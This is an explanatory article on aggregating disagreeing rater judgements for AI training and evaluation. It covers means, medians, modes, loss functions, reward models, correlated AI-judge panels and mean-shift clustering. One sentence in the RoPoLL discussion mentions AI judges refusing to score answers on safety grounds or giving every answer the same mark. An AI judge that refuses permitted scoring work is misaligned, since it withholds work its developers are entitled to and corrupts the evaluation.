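# Summarising disagreement among raters: means, modes and distributions as targets for AI feedback

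## What is being summarised when raters disagree?

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots rely on people to judge what the systems produce. These people are called raters, or in many papers annotators or labelers. A rater approves or rejects an answer, scores it, or picks the better of two. Developers use these judgements to train a model towards outputs that people like and to evaluate how good it has become. The best-known method of training on them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT.

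Raters who judge the same output often disagree, but training and evaluation both need a target. This is a number, a label or a distribution that the model learns to reproduce or that its developers score it against. Even developers who train on each judgement separately end up with one model that has to fit them all. The judgements are therefore summarised at some stage, and there is more than one way to summarise them.

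Suppose ten raters score the acceptability of one answer from 0 to 10, and give

1, 2, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 10.

The mean, or ordinary average, is 58 ÷ 10 = 5.8. No rater gave a 4, a 5 or a 6, so the mean suggests a lukewarm reaction that nobody had. The median, or middle rating, is 7.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth scores. The mode, or most common rating, is 8. The remaining option is to keep the distribution itself, with 40% of raters near 2 and 60% near 8.

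The mode in this example, 8, is the choice of a plurality (the largest group, whether or not it exceeds half), since only three of the ten raters chose exactly that score. It has the support of a majority (more than half) only if ratings of 7, 9 and 10 count as close enough. On a fine scale, exact repeats are rare, so statisticians take the mode to be the peak of the ratings' density, where the ratings are most concentrated.

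Someone who knows only the 5.8 cannot tell whether the panel was split or all ten raters gave middling scores, and someone who knows only the 8 cannot tell that four raters found the answer close to unacceptable. The developers face the same choice if they only want a verdict and set the threshold at 5. They can use a hard label, "acceptable", which replaces all ten judgements, or a soft label, which records that 60% were for and 40% against.

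### Three forms of judgement

The simplest judgement is a yes or a no. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how chat products collect it with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A rater judges each answer separately, and so can accept several answers to one question, or none.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 Malaysian participants. For each of 107 prompts on locally contested matters, three of the participants judged three AI answers. For 85 of the prompts (79%), two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three raters. A procedure that keeps only the top answer discards the other accepted answers. For instance, the answers in the third position were the top answer for only 14 prompts, but a majority of raters accepted them for 73.

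The 79% figure is weaker evidence of rival outlooks than it looks. The raters accepted about 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, two answers would have passed the threshold in roughly 80% of prompts. But the study does show how much depends on the form of the question. If the raters could only have named one best answer, the data would not have shown whether they found the others acceptable.

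A rating on a scale also records how good or bad the rater thinks something is. Lambert's example is a five-point scale that runs from "very poor" to "excellent". But raters may use a scale differently, so that one person's 7 means the same as another's 9, and some apparent disagreement is only a difference in strictness.

A preference comparison avoids that problem by asking which of two outputs is better. Interfaces often let the rater also say how much better, on a scale with a tie in the middle, though some use an even number of steps to rule out ties. According to Lambert, it is common to reduce these graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training on them.

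That reduction can change which answer wins. If all ten raters would score a second answer 6, it beats the first on the mean, 6 to 5.8. In a comparison, the first answer wins by six votes to four, because the six raters in the upper camp prefer it and the other four prefer the second. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, but the comparison ignores how far apart each rater's two scores are, so the four who gave the first answer between 1 and 3 count no more than if they had given it a 5.

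### How a judgement reaches a model

A reward model is a model that developers train on human judgements so that it can score outputs in the raters' place. It is usually a language model with a small added layer that produces a single number. Yes-or-no verdicts can teach it to predict the chance of approval, and ratings can teach it to predict the score. With comparisons the usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B to the gap between their scores, r_A and r_B:

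P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A rater is equally likely to choose either of two answers with equal scores, and has about a 73% chance of choosing an answer that scores one point higher than the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the chatbot towards the kind of answer that scores well.

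Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the baseline. Developers who have ratings instead of pairs have to convert them, for example by matching the top-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

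The third route is an AI judge, a language model that developers use in place of people to rate or compare outputs. They give it instructions, the user's question and the outputs, and it returns a score or a winner. Human judgement enters indirectly, through the instructions, the examples developers train the judge on, or the standard they check it against. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI comparison less than a cent.

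On any of these routes, the summarising can happen before training starts. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as standard to take a majority vote among the raters and train a reward model on the winner. The model then gets no information about whether the vote was unanimous or close.

### The score and the mix of answers

A summary can take effect at two points, and people can easily argue about means and modes without making clear which point they are discussing. The first is the score that a reward model or an AI judge learns to give an answer. For the answer the ten raters scored, the choice here is between 5.8, 7.5, 8 and some record of the whole spread.

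The second point is the mix of answers that the finished model gives when many people ask the same question. Suppose the chatbot could write an alternative answer that the camp of four would score near 8 and the camp of six near 2. The finished model might give the majority's answer every time. It might give that answer to 60% of the people who ask and the alternative to 40%, which would match the distribution. Or it might write something in between, which, like the mean, could please nobody.

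Choosing how to summarise the ratings does not settle which answers the model will give. If both answers are scored by their mean ratings, the majority's favourite gets 5.8 and the alternative about 4.4. A model trained without constraint to maximise the score will then give everyone the favourite. The four raters in the minority never see the answer they wanted, even though their ratings counted towards both averages.

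Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, find conflicting preferences to combine at every stage of development, from deciding whether to build a system, through data collection and labelling, to its behaviour in use. They propose treating the deployed system as a voting rule, which takes in people's preferences and produces an outcome, so that it could be judged by the criteria theorists apply to voting rules.

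Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, suggest measuring the mix of answers by pluralism fidelity, which is how closely the spread of a model's outputs in a given context matches the spread of human responses. A model can do badly on this measure even when its reward model predicts every average rating correctly.

### How often raters disagree, and why

Raters often disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected five-point ratings of 1,761 prompt-and-response pairs, with about three raters per pair, and the ratings differed in 85.3% of cases.

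This count is generous because it treats a 4 and a 5 as disagreement. The prompts also all dealt with gender, and many came from collections built to provoke bad answers. Zhang and colleagues applied a stricter rule to two earlier collections of comparisons on ordinary user requests. They counted a pair only if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that rule, raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The measured rate of disagreement depends heavily on the counting rule, but it is substantial even under the stricter one.

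Some disagreement comes from slips, such as a misread instruction, a wrong click or a tired rater. Asking the same person twice helps gauge how unsteady judgements are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants who repeated a comparison in a second session preferred the same response only 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for choices they had first marked as "much" better and 59% for "slightly" better, which is not far above chance. These percentages are rough because there were only 75 repeats in all, and near-indifference probably explains some of the reversals. They do fit research on four language tasks, cited by Xu and Jurgens (2026) in *Beyond Consensus*, in which raters gave inconsistent responses around a quarter of the time.

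Raters also disagree when a question is ambiguous. One prompt in HelpSteer2 told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One response was a prose introduction in the role of the server, and the other was a command prompt ready for input. Both readings of the prompt are sensible, and raters split according to which one they had in mind. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963.

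Raters also disagree because their values or tastes differ. One prompt in MultiPref was about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response rejected the idea while the other listed methods. Two raters can understand both responses, read them carefully and still prefer different ones. Much more often, the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues sorted by hand were about milder matters, such as how long an answer should be.

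These sources of disagreement can produce identical scores. The four low scores in the ten-rater example could come from people who misread the question, who read it in a second legitimate way, or who object to the answer on principle. Which of these a summary should preserve is a separate dispute.

### From one correct label to human label variation

For most of the history of machine learning this question hardly arose, because researchers assumed that every item had one correct label and that raters who disagreed with it were mistaken. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene introduced the classic method for recovering that label, which estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together. It starts with a guess at the labels, uses it to estimate each rater's error rates, then guesses again with more weight on reliable raters, and repeats until the estimates stop changing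 much. Many later methods build on it, as Xu and Jurgens recount, by refining the estimates of rater skill and item difficulty. They still treat each item as having one true label and any dissenting judgement as an error.

That works for questions such as whether a photograph contains a bird. It worked less well once researchers began paying crowds of ordinary people to label text for toxicity, emotion or implied meaning. In 2015 Aroyo and Welty questioned whether crowd judgements reflect a single truth. In 2019 Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, a task generally considered objective, and found plausible variation in at least a fifth of their data.

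Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, grouped these strands under the term "human label variation", which means plausible differences between labels, as opposed to errors such as attention slips. Plank chose "variation" over "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. The paper sorts existing methods into those that resolve variation, by voting or by deleting contested items, and those that keep it, by training on the separate judgements or on soft labels. It also points out that most papers introducing methods of the second kind still tested them against hard labels.

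The people who trained chatbots on human feedback met the problem early. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task in much the same way and were trying to be consistent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. It listed their disagreement as a caveat to any claim that the model followed "human preferences".

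Practice has changed less than theory. Xu and colleagues argue that variation among raters is worth preserving for its own sake, as a record of the plurality of human values, and they complain that the major public preference datasets either use one rater per item or publish only the combined label. HelpSteer2 is a partial exception. It first included only average scores, but the individual ratings were added later, so others can compute a median, find a mode or look at the whole distribution.

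## When is the average the right summary?

Any single number that replaces ten differing ratings will miss most of them. The best number depends on the loss function, the rule that sets a penalty for the gap between the chosen number and each rating. The mean, the median and the mode each minimise a different loss.

### A different loss for each summary

Under squared error the penalty is the gap multiplied by itself, so a miss of 4 points costs sixteen times as much as a miss of 1. For ratings x₁, …, xₙ and a chosen number c, the total penalty is

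L(c) = (x₁ − c)² + … + (xₙ − c)²

The slope of the total squared error as c changes is −2 × (sum of the ratings − n × c). It is zero when c equals the sum divided by n, which is the mean. The curve is U-shaped, so this is its lowest point. For the ten raters who gave 1, 2, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 10, the total is 103.6 + 10 × (5.8 − c)². Setting c to 5.8 makes the second term zero and leaves 103.6, the smallest total any c can give.

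Absolute error is the size of the gap between c and a rating. Raising c slightly moves it closer to every rating above it and the same amount farther from every rating below it. The total error therefore keeps falling until as many ratings lie below c as above it, which makes c the median. For these ten ratings, any number from 7 to 8 gives the same minimum total, and 7.5 is chosen by convention.

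Zero-one loss charges 1 for any miss, large or small. The best choice is then whatever number the most raters gave.

| Chosen number | Total squared error | Total absolute error | Exact misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 5.8 | 103.6 | 30.4 | 10 |
| Median, 7.5 | 132.5 | 28 | 10 |
| Mode, 8 | 152 | 28 | 7 |

So developers can choose a summary without noticing. Training a reward model to predict individual ratings under squared error pushes its predictions toward each answer's mean rating, even if nobody averaged the ratings beforehand. Absolute error pushes them toward the median. Huber loss, the subject of *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021), falls between the two because it grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones. If errors of more than 2 points count as large, the prediction that minimises Huber loss for the ten raters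 is 6.75.

The mode is harder to aim for. Zero-one loss works for whole-number ratings, and according to *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) it is essentially the only loss that does. On a continuous scale, almost no guess matches a rating exactly, so the loss needs a tolerance. If any guess within 1.5 points counts as a hit, the best guess for the ten raters is 8.5, which covers the whole upper camp. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) explains that minimising such a loss gives the midpoint of the interval of that width that contains the most ratings, and gives the mode only in the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, proved that for continuous data the mode cannot be found exactly by minimising a loss, even by predicting a few other well-behaved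 quantities and computing the mode from them.

### Errors around a shared truth

The best-known argument for averaging comes from a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton analysed the 787 usable guesses in *Vox Populi* (1907) and found that the median was within 1% of the true weight.

Galton's published figures contained small errors. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found that the ox's weight and the mean guess were both 1,197 lb, while the median guess was 1,208 lb. Half of the competitors had guessed below 1,162 lb or above 1,236 lb, so the mean was far more accurate than a typical guess.

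The usual explanation treats each judgement as the truth plus an error. If the errors are independent, average zero and have variance σ², the mean of n judgements has variance σ²/n. Its typical error therefore shrinks with the square root of n, so the mean of a hundred judgements has a tenth of the typical error of one. The guesses in Plymouth had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, which implies a typical error of about 2 lb for the mean of 787 guesses. If the guesses had no shared bias, their mean was likely to be close to the true weight, though an exact match was lucky.

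The median usually uses such data less efficiently. Galton's biographer Karl Pearson notes its larger probable error in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. When errors are normally distributed, a median needs about 57% more raters than a mean to reach the same precision. Its 11 lb miss in Plymouth also had another cause. Low guesses strayed further than high ones, and they happened to pull the mean down from the median to the true weight. Wallis points out that trimming the extreme guesses from both ends would have made the estimate worse. In other cases, a long tail of bad guesses could just as easily pull the mean away from the true value.

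Averaging does nothing about errors that the raters share. If every rater overrates long answers by a point, the mean of a million ratings is still a point too high. Partly shared errors are a milder version of the same problem. When the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, n raters carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

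Adding more AI judges to a panel soon adds little information, because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6, however many were added. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten open-weight judges, which makes them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges even when all ten agree. Varying the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

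Galton noted that the guesses were free of passion and "uninfluenced by oratory and the like". Raters who follow the same instructions, or who have read the same examples of good answers, are less independent than Galton's guessers were.

### When there is no shared truth

The ten raters may not be estimating anything. If four of them object to an answer on principle and six like it, their mean score of 5.8 is not a better measurement of something each of them saw imperfectly. With a thousand raters split in the same proportions, the mean would be accurate to about 0.1, but there would still be no rater whose score was near it.

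A second argument for the mean still holds here because it doesn't assume a shared truth. If a rating measures how much an answer is worth to a person, the mean is the total benefit divided by the number of people. A second answer that all ten would score 6 has the higher mean, despite losing the vote, because if it replaced the first, the lower camp would gain 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 16 points and the upper camp would lose 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 14. Someone who thinks that strong objections should outweigh mild enthusiasm therefore has a reason to use the mean.

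This is a reason to average scores, but a much weaker reason to average the answers themselves. If half the users want a reply of 50 words and half want 500, a reply of 275 words may be a fair compromise or may annoy everyone. To find out, a developer would have to ask people to score the 275-word reply.

The argument for the mean also holds only if every step on the scale matters equally. Suppose three raters score two answers on a five-point scale from "very poor" to "excellent". The first answer gets 3, 3 and 3, and the second gets 1, 4 and 5. The second has the higher mean, 3.33 to 3. But if the step from "very poor" to "poor" matters three times as much as each of the other steps, "very poor" should count as −1. The second answer's mean then drops to 2.67, below the first's, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed.

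Such relabelling does not change which rating is the median, as long as the words stay in the same order. The rival's middle rating is "good" and the first answer's is "average" under either numbering. The drawback is that the rival would still have the higher median even if the dissenting rater thought it dangerous.

A point on the scale also has to mean the same thing for every rater. A rater who uses the whole scale moves the mean more than one who stays between 4 and 6, even if the two feel equally strongly. Developers can rescale each rater's scores to a common spread, but that assumes everyone feels equally strongly, and differences in strength of feeling are part of what the average was supposed to measure.

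### Why the median resists exaggeration

Galton himself preferred the median, for political reasons. He argued that a majority of voters would condemn any other estimate as too high or too low. He was thinking of juries that set damages and committees that vote sums of money. In the chapter *Statistical Investigations*, Pearson quotes Galton's complaint that an average gives cranks voting power "in proportion to their crankiness". If eleven jurors propose £1,000 and the twelfth proposes £100,000, the mean is £9,250 and the median is £1,000.

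Even a reasonable rater can have a motive to exploit this. Suppose each of the ten wants the result to be as close as possible to their honest rating. The one who honestly gives 3 can lower the mean from 5.8 to 5.5 by reporting 0. The median stays at 7.5 because it depends on how many ratings lie below it, not how far below. That rater could change the median only by reporting a number above 7, which would move it up, further from 3.

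When a panel has an even number of raters, a rater can sometimes move the median closer to their true rating by misreporting it. Suppose the two middle ratings are 7 and 8, and the next rating down is 6 or lower. The median is 7.5, but the rater who gave 7 can lower it to exactly 7 by reporting 6. Using the lower of the two middle ratings instead of their midpoint prevents this.

The median is less steady when a panel is split. In *Ballot Box*, a reply to a reader, Galton (1907) observed that removing one value shifts the median by only half a place in the ranking. If the middle of the scale is empty, half a place can mean a large change in score. If the rater who gave 7 switches to 3, the mean falls by 0.4 and the median falls by 2, to 5.5. So the median protects against extreme ratings, but it can move more than the mean when a few raters change sides.

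With AI judges, malfunction is a bigger worry than strategic scoring. A judge may refuse to score an answer on safety grounds, or give every answer the same mark. *RoPoLL* (2026) shows that corrupted judges can bias a panel's mean without limit, however large the panel. That result assumes unbounded scores. On a scale from 0 to 10, one corrupted judge in ten can move the mean by at most one point. The paper replaces the mean with the geometric median, which treats each judge's scores on several criteria as a point in space and picks the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. This method tolerates corruption of up to half the panel.

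The choice between mean and median can change many scores. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems that interview simulated legal clients and then write a memo. Three AI judges check the work against points that legal experts drew up, and the benchmark takes the median of their scores. Switching to the mean would change the score for addressing the legal issues by 0.066 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. About half of the 31,640 such scores would move by more than 0.05. If two judges give 1 on a yes-or-no point and the third gives 0, the median is 1, the majority's verdict, while the mean is 0.67, a score none of the judges gave.

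In a check on 422 points, the panel agreed with the majority of human experts 95.5% of the time. This is good evidence for the panel, but it doesn't show that the median is more accurate than the mean, because the check did not test a version that used means. A mean of 0.67 does at least show that a judge dissented. The benchmark excludes a judge when the system under test comes from that judge's developer, and it averages the other two scores because two judges who disagree have no majority. The leaderboard therefore compares means for some systems with medians for others.

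### Averaging whole value models

Raters can score only some of the cases a deployed system will have to handle. One response is to model each person's values and average the models. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) does this with data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The data contained 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people.

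The method describes each possible outcome x by 23 numbers, such as how many children or doctors would die and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Voter i has a matching list of 23 weights, βᵢ. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up gives that voter's score for the outcome, βᵢ·x. The chance that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(βᵢ·x − βᵢ·z)

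where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a gap in scores into a probability. The researchers chose the weights that made each voter's recorded choices most probable, then took the plain average of all 1.3 million lists. In a new dilemma, the car would pick the outcome that scores highest under the average weights.

Because the scores are weighted sums, averaging the voters' weights gives each outcome exactly the average of the scores from the voters' own models. This average is a mean of utilities, and it can be calculated even for cases that nobody has judged. Averaging the weights once, in advance, replaces 1.3 million calculations during an emergency.

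To check how much the compression loses, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices with those of Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often, on average, they beat the others. They applied Borda count to rankings sampled from the individual models. The two methods picked the same winner in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Both use the same fitted models, so their agreement is not evidence that those models describe the voters well. Each voter had made only about 14 choices, which is few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with ten weights and 30 choices per voter, the method recovered the group's preferred option 84% of the time. The researchers expect much of the noise to cancel in the average. This is Galton's argument, and it depends on the same assumption of independence.

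A subtler difficulty is that averaging the weights gives more influence to consistent voters, who do not necessarily care more. The random part of the model has a fixed size, so a voter who applies one rule without exception gets larger weights than a voter who wavers, and larger weights count for more in the average. In a related criticism of parallel work on kidney allocation, the paper argues that if people favour a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, that does not mean society values the young patient nine times as much.

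Averaging also hides groups of raters who disagree with each other. The averaged model has one set of weights with random noise around it, and under such a model the common voting rules all accept the same winner. These rules can produce different winners when voters are divided, but averaging removes the division from the model, and a minority can lose every dilemma. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest keeping a few models instead of one, but their shortcut for finding a winner would then no longer apply.

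### Summarising attributes separately

Judgements often have several parts, and it matters whether the summarising happens before or after someone puts the parts together. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had a panel of four AI judges rule on 378 actions in a strategy exercise. For each action a judge set a difficulty and a modifier, and the action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reached the difficulty. On one action the judges gave these rulings:

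| Judge | Difficulty | Modifier | Roll needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | +3 | 11 | 50% |
| Second | 11 | +3 | 8 | 65% |
| Third | 17 | +9 | 8 | 65% |
| Fourth | 12 | +6 | 6 | 75% |

The second and third judges' rulings look far apart but imply the same chance of success. Taking the median of each column separately gives a difficulty of 13 and a modifier of +4.5. No judge proposed that pair or the 60% chance it implies. The median of the four judges' chances is 65%. Across the exercise, the two procedures disagreed on 307 of the 378 rulings, by about two points of difficulty on average, or roughly ten percentage points in the chance of success. Epstein therefore converts each judge's ruling into a single probability before taking the median.

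The mean works better here. The average difficulty minus the average modifier is 8.25, which is also the average of the four differences, because the order of averaging and subtracting doesn't matter. The geometric median would not have solved the problem, because it would treat the second and third judges as far apart even though they agree on everything that affects the outcome.

Summarising yes-or-no attributes separately can reverse the raters' majority verdict. Suppose an answer is acceptable only if it is both accurate and safe. One rater says it is both, the second says it is accurate but unsafe, and the third says it is safe but inaccurate. Two of the three find it accurate and two find it safe, so a developer who summarises each attribute first will accept the answer, even though two of the three raters would have rejected it.

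## How is the most common judgement found, and what does mean shift add?

When raters choose from a short list of labels, the mode is found by counting votes. Ties need an extra rule, and the choice of rule can matter a good deal. In AfriHate, a collection of texts in African languages, raters labelled each text as hate, abuse or neutral. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that when four raters split two against two, the dataset's creators gave priority to "hate". A team more worried about censorship could have given priority to "neutral" and got different training data from the same votes.

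Counting labels can also miss a majority that is split between similar labels. If three of seven raters say neutral, two say hate and two say abuse, "neutral" wins although four raters objected to the text. Counting treats all three labels as equally different, but hate and abuse are closer to each other than either is to neutral.

### Why ratings need smoothing

Numerical ratings have the same problem, and finer scales make it worse. The ten raters introduced earlier gave 1, 2, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 10, so the most common score is 8. Suppose the scale had allowed half points, and the three who gave 8 had given 7.5, 8 and 8.5. The most common score would then be 2, the only one given twice, even though no rating had changed by more than half a point and six of the ten raters would still like the answer.

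A kernel density estimate fixes this by replacing each rating with a small hump and adding the humps together. For n ratings x₁, …, xₙ, the height of the estimate at a point x is

p(x) = (1/nh) × Σ G((x − xᵢ)/h)

The kernel G sets the shape of the hump, and the bandwidth h sets its width. A Gaussian kernel is a bell curve. An Epanechnikov kernel is an upside-down parabola that falls to zero at distance h, so ratings farther than h from a point have no effect on p there. The mode is the highest point of p, and any lower peaks may mark other groups of raters with similar judgements.

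The same method works for opinions with more than one dimension if G depends on the distance between two points. A point could be one rater's scores on several criteria. It could also be an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces from a written opinion so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.

### How mean shift climbs to a peak

Mean shift starts at some point x, replaces it with a weighted average of the ratings, and repeats until x stops moving:

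x ← Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h) xᵢ / Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

The kernel K gives more weight to ratings close to x. The simplest choice is a flat kernel, which gives weight 1 to every rating within distance h of x and weight 0 to the rest, so each step moves x to the ordinary mean of the ratings within h. Developers run this from every rating. Raters whose starting points lead to the same peak form a camp.

This example applies mean shift to the ten ratings with a radius of 2, including ratings exactly 2 away. A point starting at 7 has a window from 5 to 9, which contains 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, so it moves to their mean, 8. The window around 8 also includes the 10, so the point moves to 50 ÷ 6 = 8.33. The window around 8.33 contains the same six ratings, so the point stays there. All six high ratings end up at 8.33 and all four low ratings at 2. The half-point version of the ratings gives the same two peaks.

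A flat-kernel update never lowers the Epanechnikov density, whose height is proportional to the sum of 1 − (distance/h)² over the ratings within h. The mean of those ratings has the smallest total squared distance to them, so moving there maximises their sum. Any rating now outside the window contributes zero instead of a negative number, and any rating that enters adds to the sum. In the example, the sum rises from 3.25 at 7 to 4.5 at 8 and 4.67 at 8.33.

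With a Gaussian kernel, the humps and the weights have the same shape. Carreira-Perpiñán (2015), in *A review of mean-shift algorithms for clustering*, derives the update by setting the slope of the density to zero and rearranging the terms. Each step then has the length

shift = h² × p′(x) / p(x)

where p′(x) is the slope. The point moves uphill, and it moves further where ratings are sparse. Nobody has to choose a step size.

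For a single rating scale, mean shift is convenient but not necessary, because a computer could just as well calculate the density at a thousand evenly spaced scores and pick the score where it is highest. With five criteria, a grid that fine would need 10¹⁵ points, whereas mean shift only follows one path from each rating. Unlike a search for the highest point, mean shift also assigns every rater to a peak.

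### History and proofs of convergence

Carreira-Perpiñán suspects that people have discovered the algorithm many times because it is so simple. Fukunaga and Hostetler introduced the term "mean shift" in 1975 for a version that moves all the data points at each step and computes the next averages from the moved points. In 1995, Cheng studied the convergence of both this version and the one that keeps the data fixed. Comaniciu and Meer made the fixed-data version popular in 2002 by using it to divide images into regions. The 1975 version is poorly suited to finding camps of raters because, with a Gaussian kernel, it eventually draws every point to the same place whatever the bandwidth, so the user has to stop it at the right moment.

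Even if the density at the point never falls, the point may not settle. *Generalized mean shift with triangular kernel profile* (2020) separates three increasingly strong guarantees: the density never falls, the point converges to somewhere flat, and the point converges to a peak. That flat place could be the bottom of the valley between two camps, although a starting point would have to land there exactly.

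Comaniciu and Meer's proof that the point converges contained an error. Aliyari Ghassabeh (2014), in *On the Convergence of the Mean Shift Algorithm in the One-Dimensional Space*, proved convergence for data on a single scale with the Gaussian kernel and similar kernels. After enough steps the point moves in only one direction, and since it cannot leave the range of the data, it must converge. In a simulation with 1,000 points drawn from two bell curves centred on −3 and 3, all ten starting points moved steadily to one centre or the other.

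*Convergence Analysis of Mean Shift* (Yamasaki and Tanaka, 2023) extended the convergence guarantee to a wider class of kernels in any number of dimensions. Earlier work had already shown that the algorithm stops after a finite number of steps with the Epanechnikov density. Convergence is therefore not a practical worry for ordinary ratings. But a single run may stop at a minor peak, so it is important to start a run from every rating.

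With a flat kernel, the result for a small panel can depend on whether a rating exactly at the edge of the window counts, and Yamasaki and Tanaka note that published analyses differ on this. If it does not count, ratings of 7 and 8 end at 8 while ratings of 9 and 10 end at 8.33, so one camp looks like two. Carreira-Perpiñán recommends merging end points that lie very close together. This is meant to remove rounding differences, but a large enough tolerance would also merge these two end points.

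### The bandwidth decides how many camps there are

The same ten ratings can produce one camp or seven:

| Radius of the flat kernel | Where the ten raters end up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Seven peaks, one for each distinct score |
| 2 | 2 (four raters) and 8.33 (six) |
| 5 | 5.8 (four), 6.33 (one), 7.57 (three) and 8.33 (two) |
| 6 | 5.8 (all ten) |

At a radius of 0.5, the tallest peak is at 8, the score with the most votes. At a radius of 6, the only peak is at the mean. Mean shift can therefore give the plurality vote, the mean or something in between, depending on the radius, so anyone who uses it to report "the mode" has chosen one of these summaries.

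The four peaks at radius 5 come from the kernel. Ratings enter and leave the window abruptly as it slides, which can create peaks that don't correspond to any real grouping. Carreira-Perpiñán warns that the Epanechnikov density is prone to such peaks and reports that the Gaussian kernel gives better results in practice. On a single scale, the Gaussian is the only kernel that never creates a new peak as the bandwidth grows.

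A Gaussian kernel can mislead in a different way. For the ten ratings, the two peaks merge at a bandwidth of about 2.5, leaving one at about 8, not 5.8. Mean shift then moves the four ratings of 3 or less to 8 along with the rest. A developer who looked only at the result would conclude that all ten raters liked the answer.

Most rules for choosing a bandwidth aim for an accurate estimate of the whole density. Zhou and Huang (2017), in *Bandwidth selection for nonparametric modal regression*, found that the resulting bandwidths are usually poor for locating peaks. In simulations with between one and five true peaks, even the best possible bandwidth for estimating the density gave much noisier peaks than the best one for estimating the peaks. One of their alternatives hides each data point in turn, measures its squared distance from the nearest estimated peak, and multiplies this by the square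 of the number of peaks. The multiplication penalises bandwidths that produce peaks everywhere.

Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2013), in *Nonparametric Inference For Density Modes*, instead test whether each peak is real. They use mean shift to find candidate peaks in one half of the data, then use the other half to check whether the density curves downwards there. With 200 draws from a single bell curve and a bandwidth far too small, mean shift found many candidates and the test rejected all of them. They suggest choosing the bandwidth at which the most peaks pass, although they had no full theory for this rule. The test is of little use for one answer with ten ratings, since each half would contain five.

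For small panels, it is more practical to try a range of bandwidths and see which peaks persist. The ten raters form the same two camps at every flat-kernel radius of at least 2 and less than 4, which is a good sign that the split is not an accident of the chosen bandwidth. The bandwidth represents how far apart two scores can be and still reflect much the same opinion. Developers could estimate this by asking raters to score the same answer twice. If one person's score typically moves by 1.5 points, a 1-point gap between two people is no evidence of separate camps.

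### Mixtures of ratings

A brief search of papers from 2024 onwards found no published use of mean shift on raters' judgements for AI feedback. The case for using it therefore rests on its mathematics and its record in other fields, mainly image processing. Researchers who look for groups of like-minded raters have used other methods.

A Gaussian mixture describes the ratings as a sum of a few bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight. Fitting adjusts these numbers to make the observed ratings as probable as possible. The weights directly estimate the size of each camp of raters, which is an advantage over a density estimate. But the user has to decide how many curves to allow, and the result can depend on where the fitting starts. Two curves that lie close together can also add up to a single peak, so a second curve doesn't always indicate a second camp.

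Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, fitted mixtures to ratings of how similar two sentences are in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 5. In one pair, one sentence described a man carrying a canoe with a dog, and the other described a dog carrying a man in a canoe. Fifteen language researchers gave scores from 0 to 3.5, and the fitted curve had three peaks. The average, 1.7, didn't show that the raters disagreed about how much it matters who carries whom. The curve for another pair, about grating a carrot and grating an "orange food", had two peaks.

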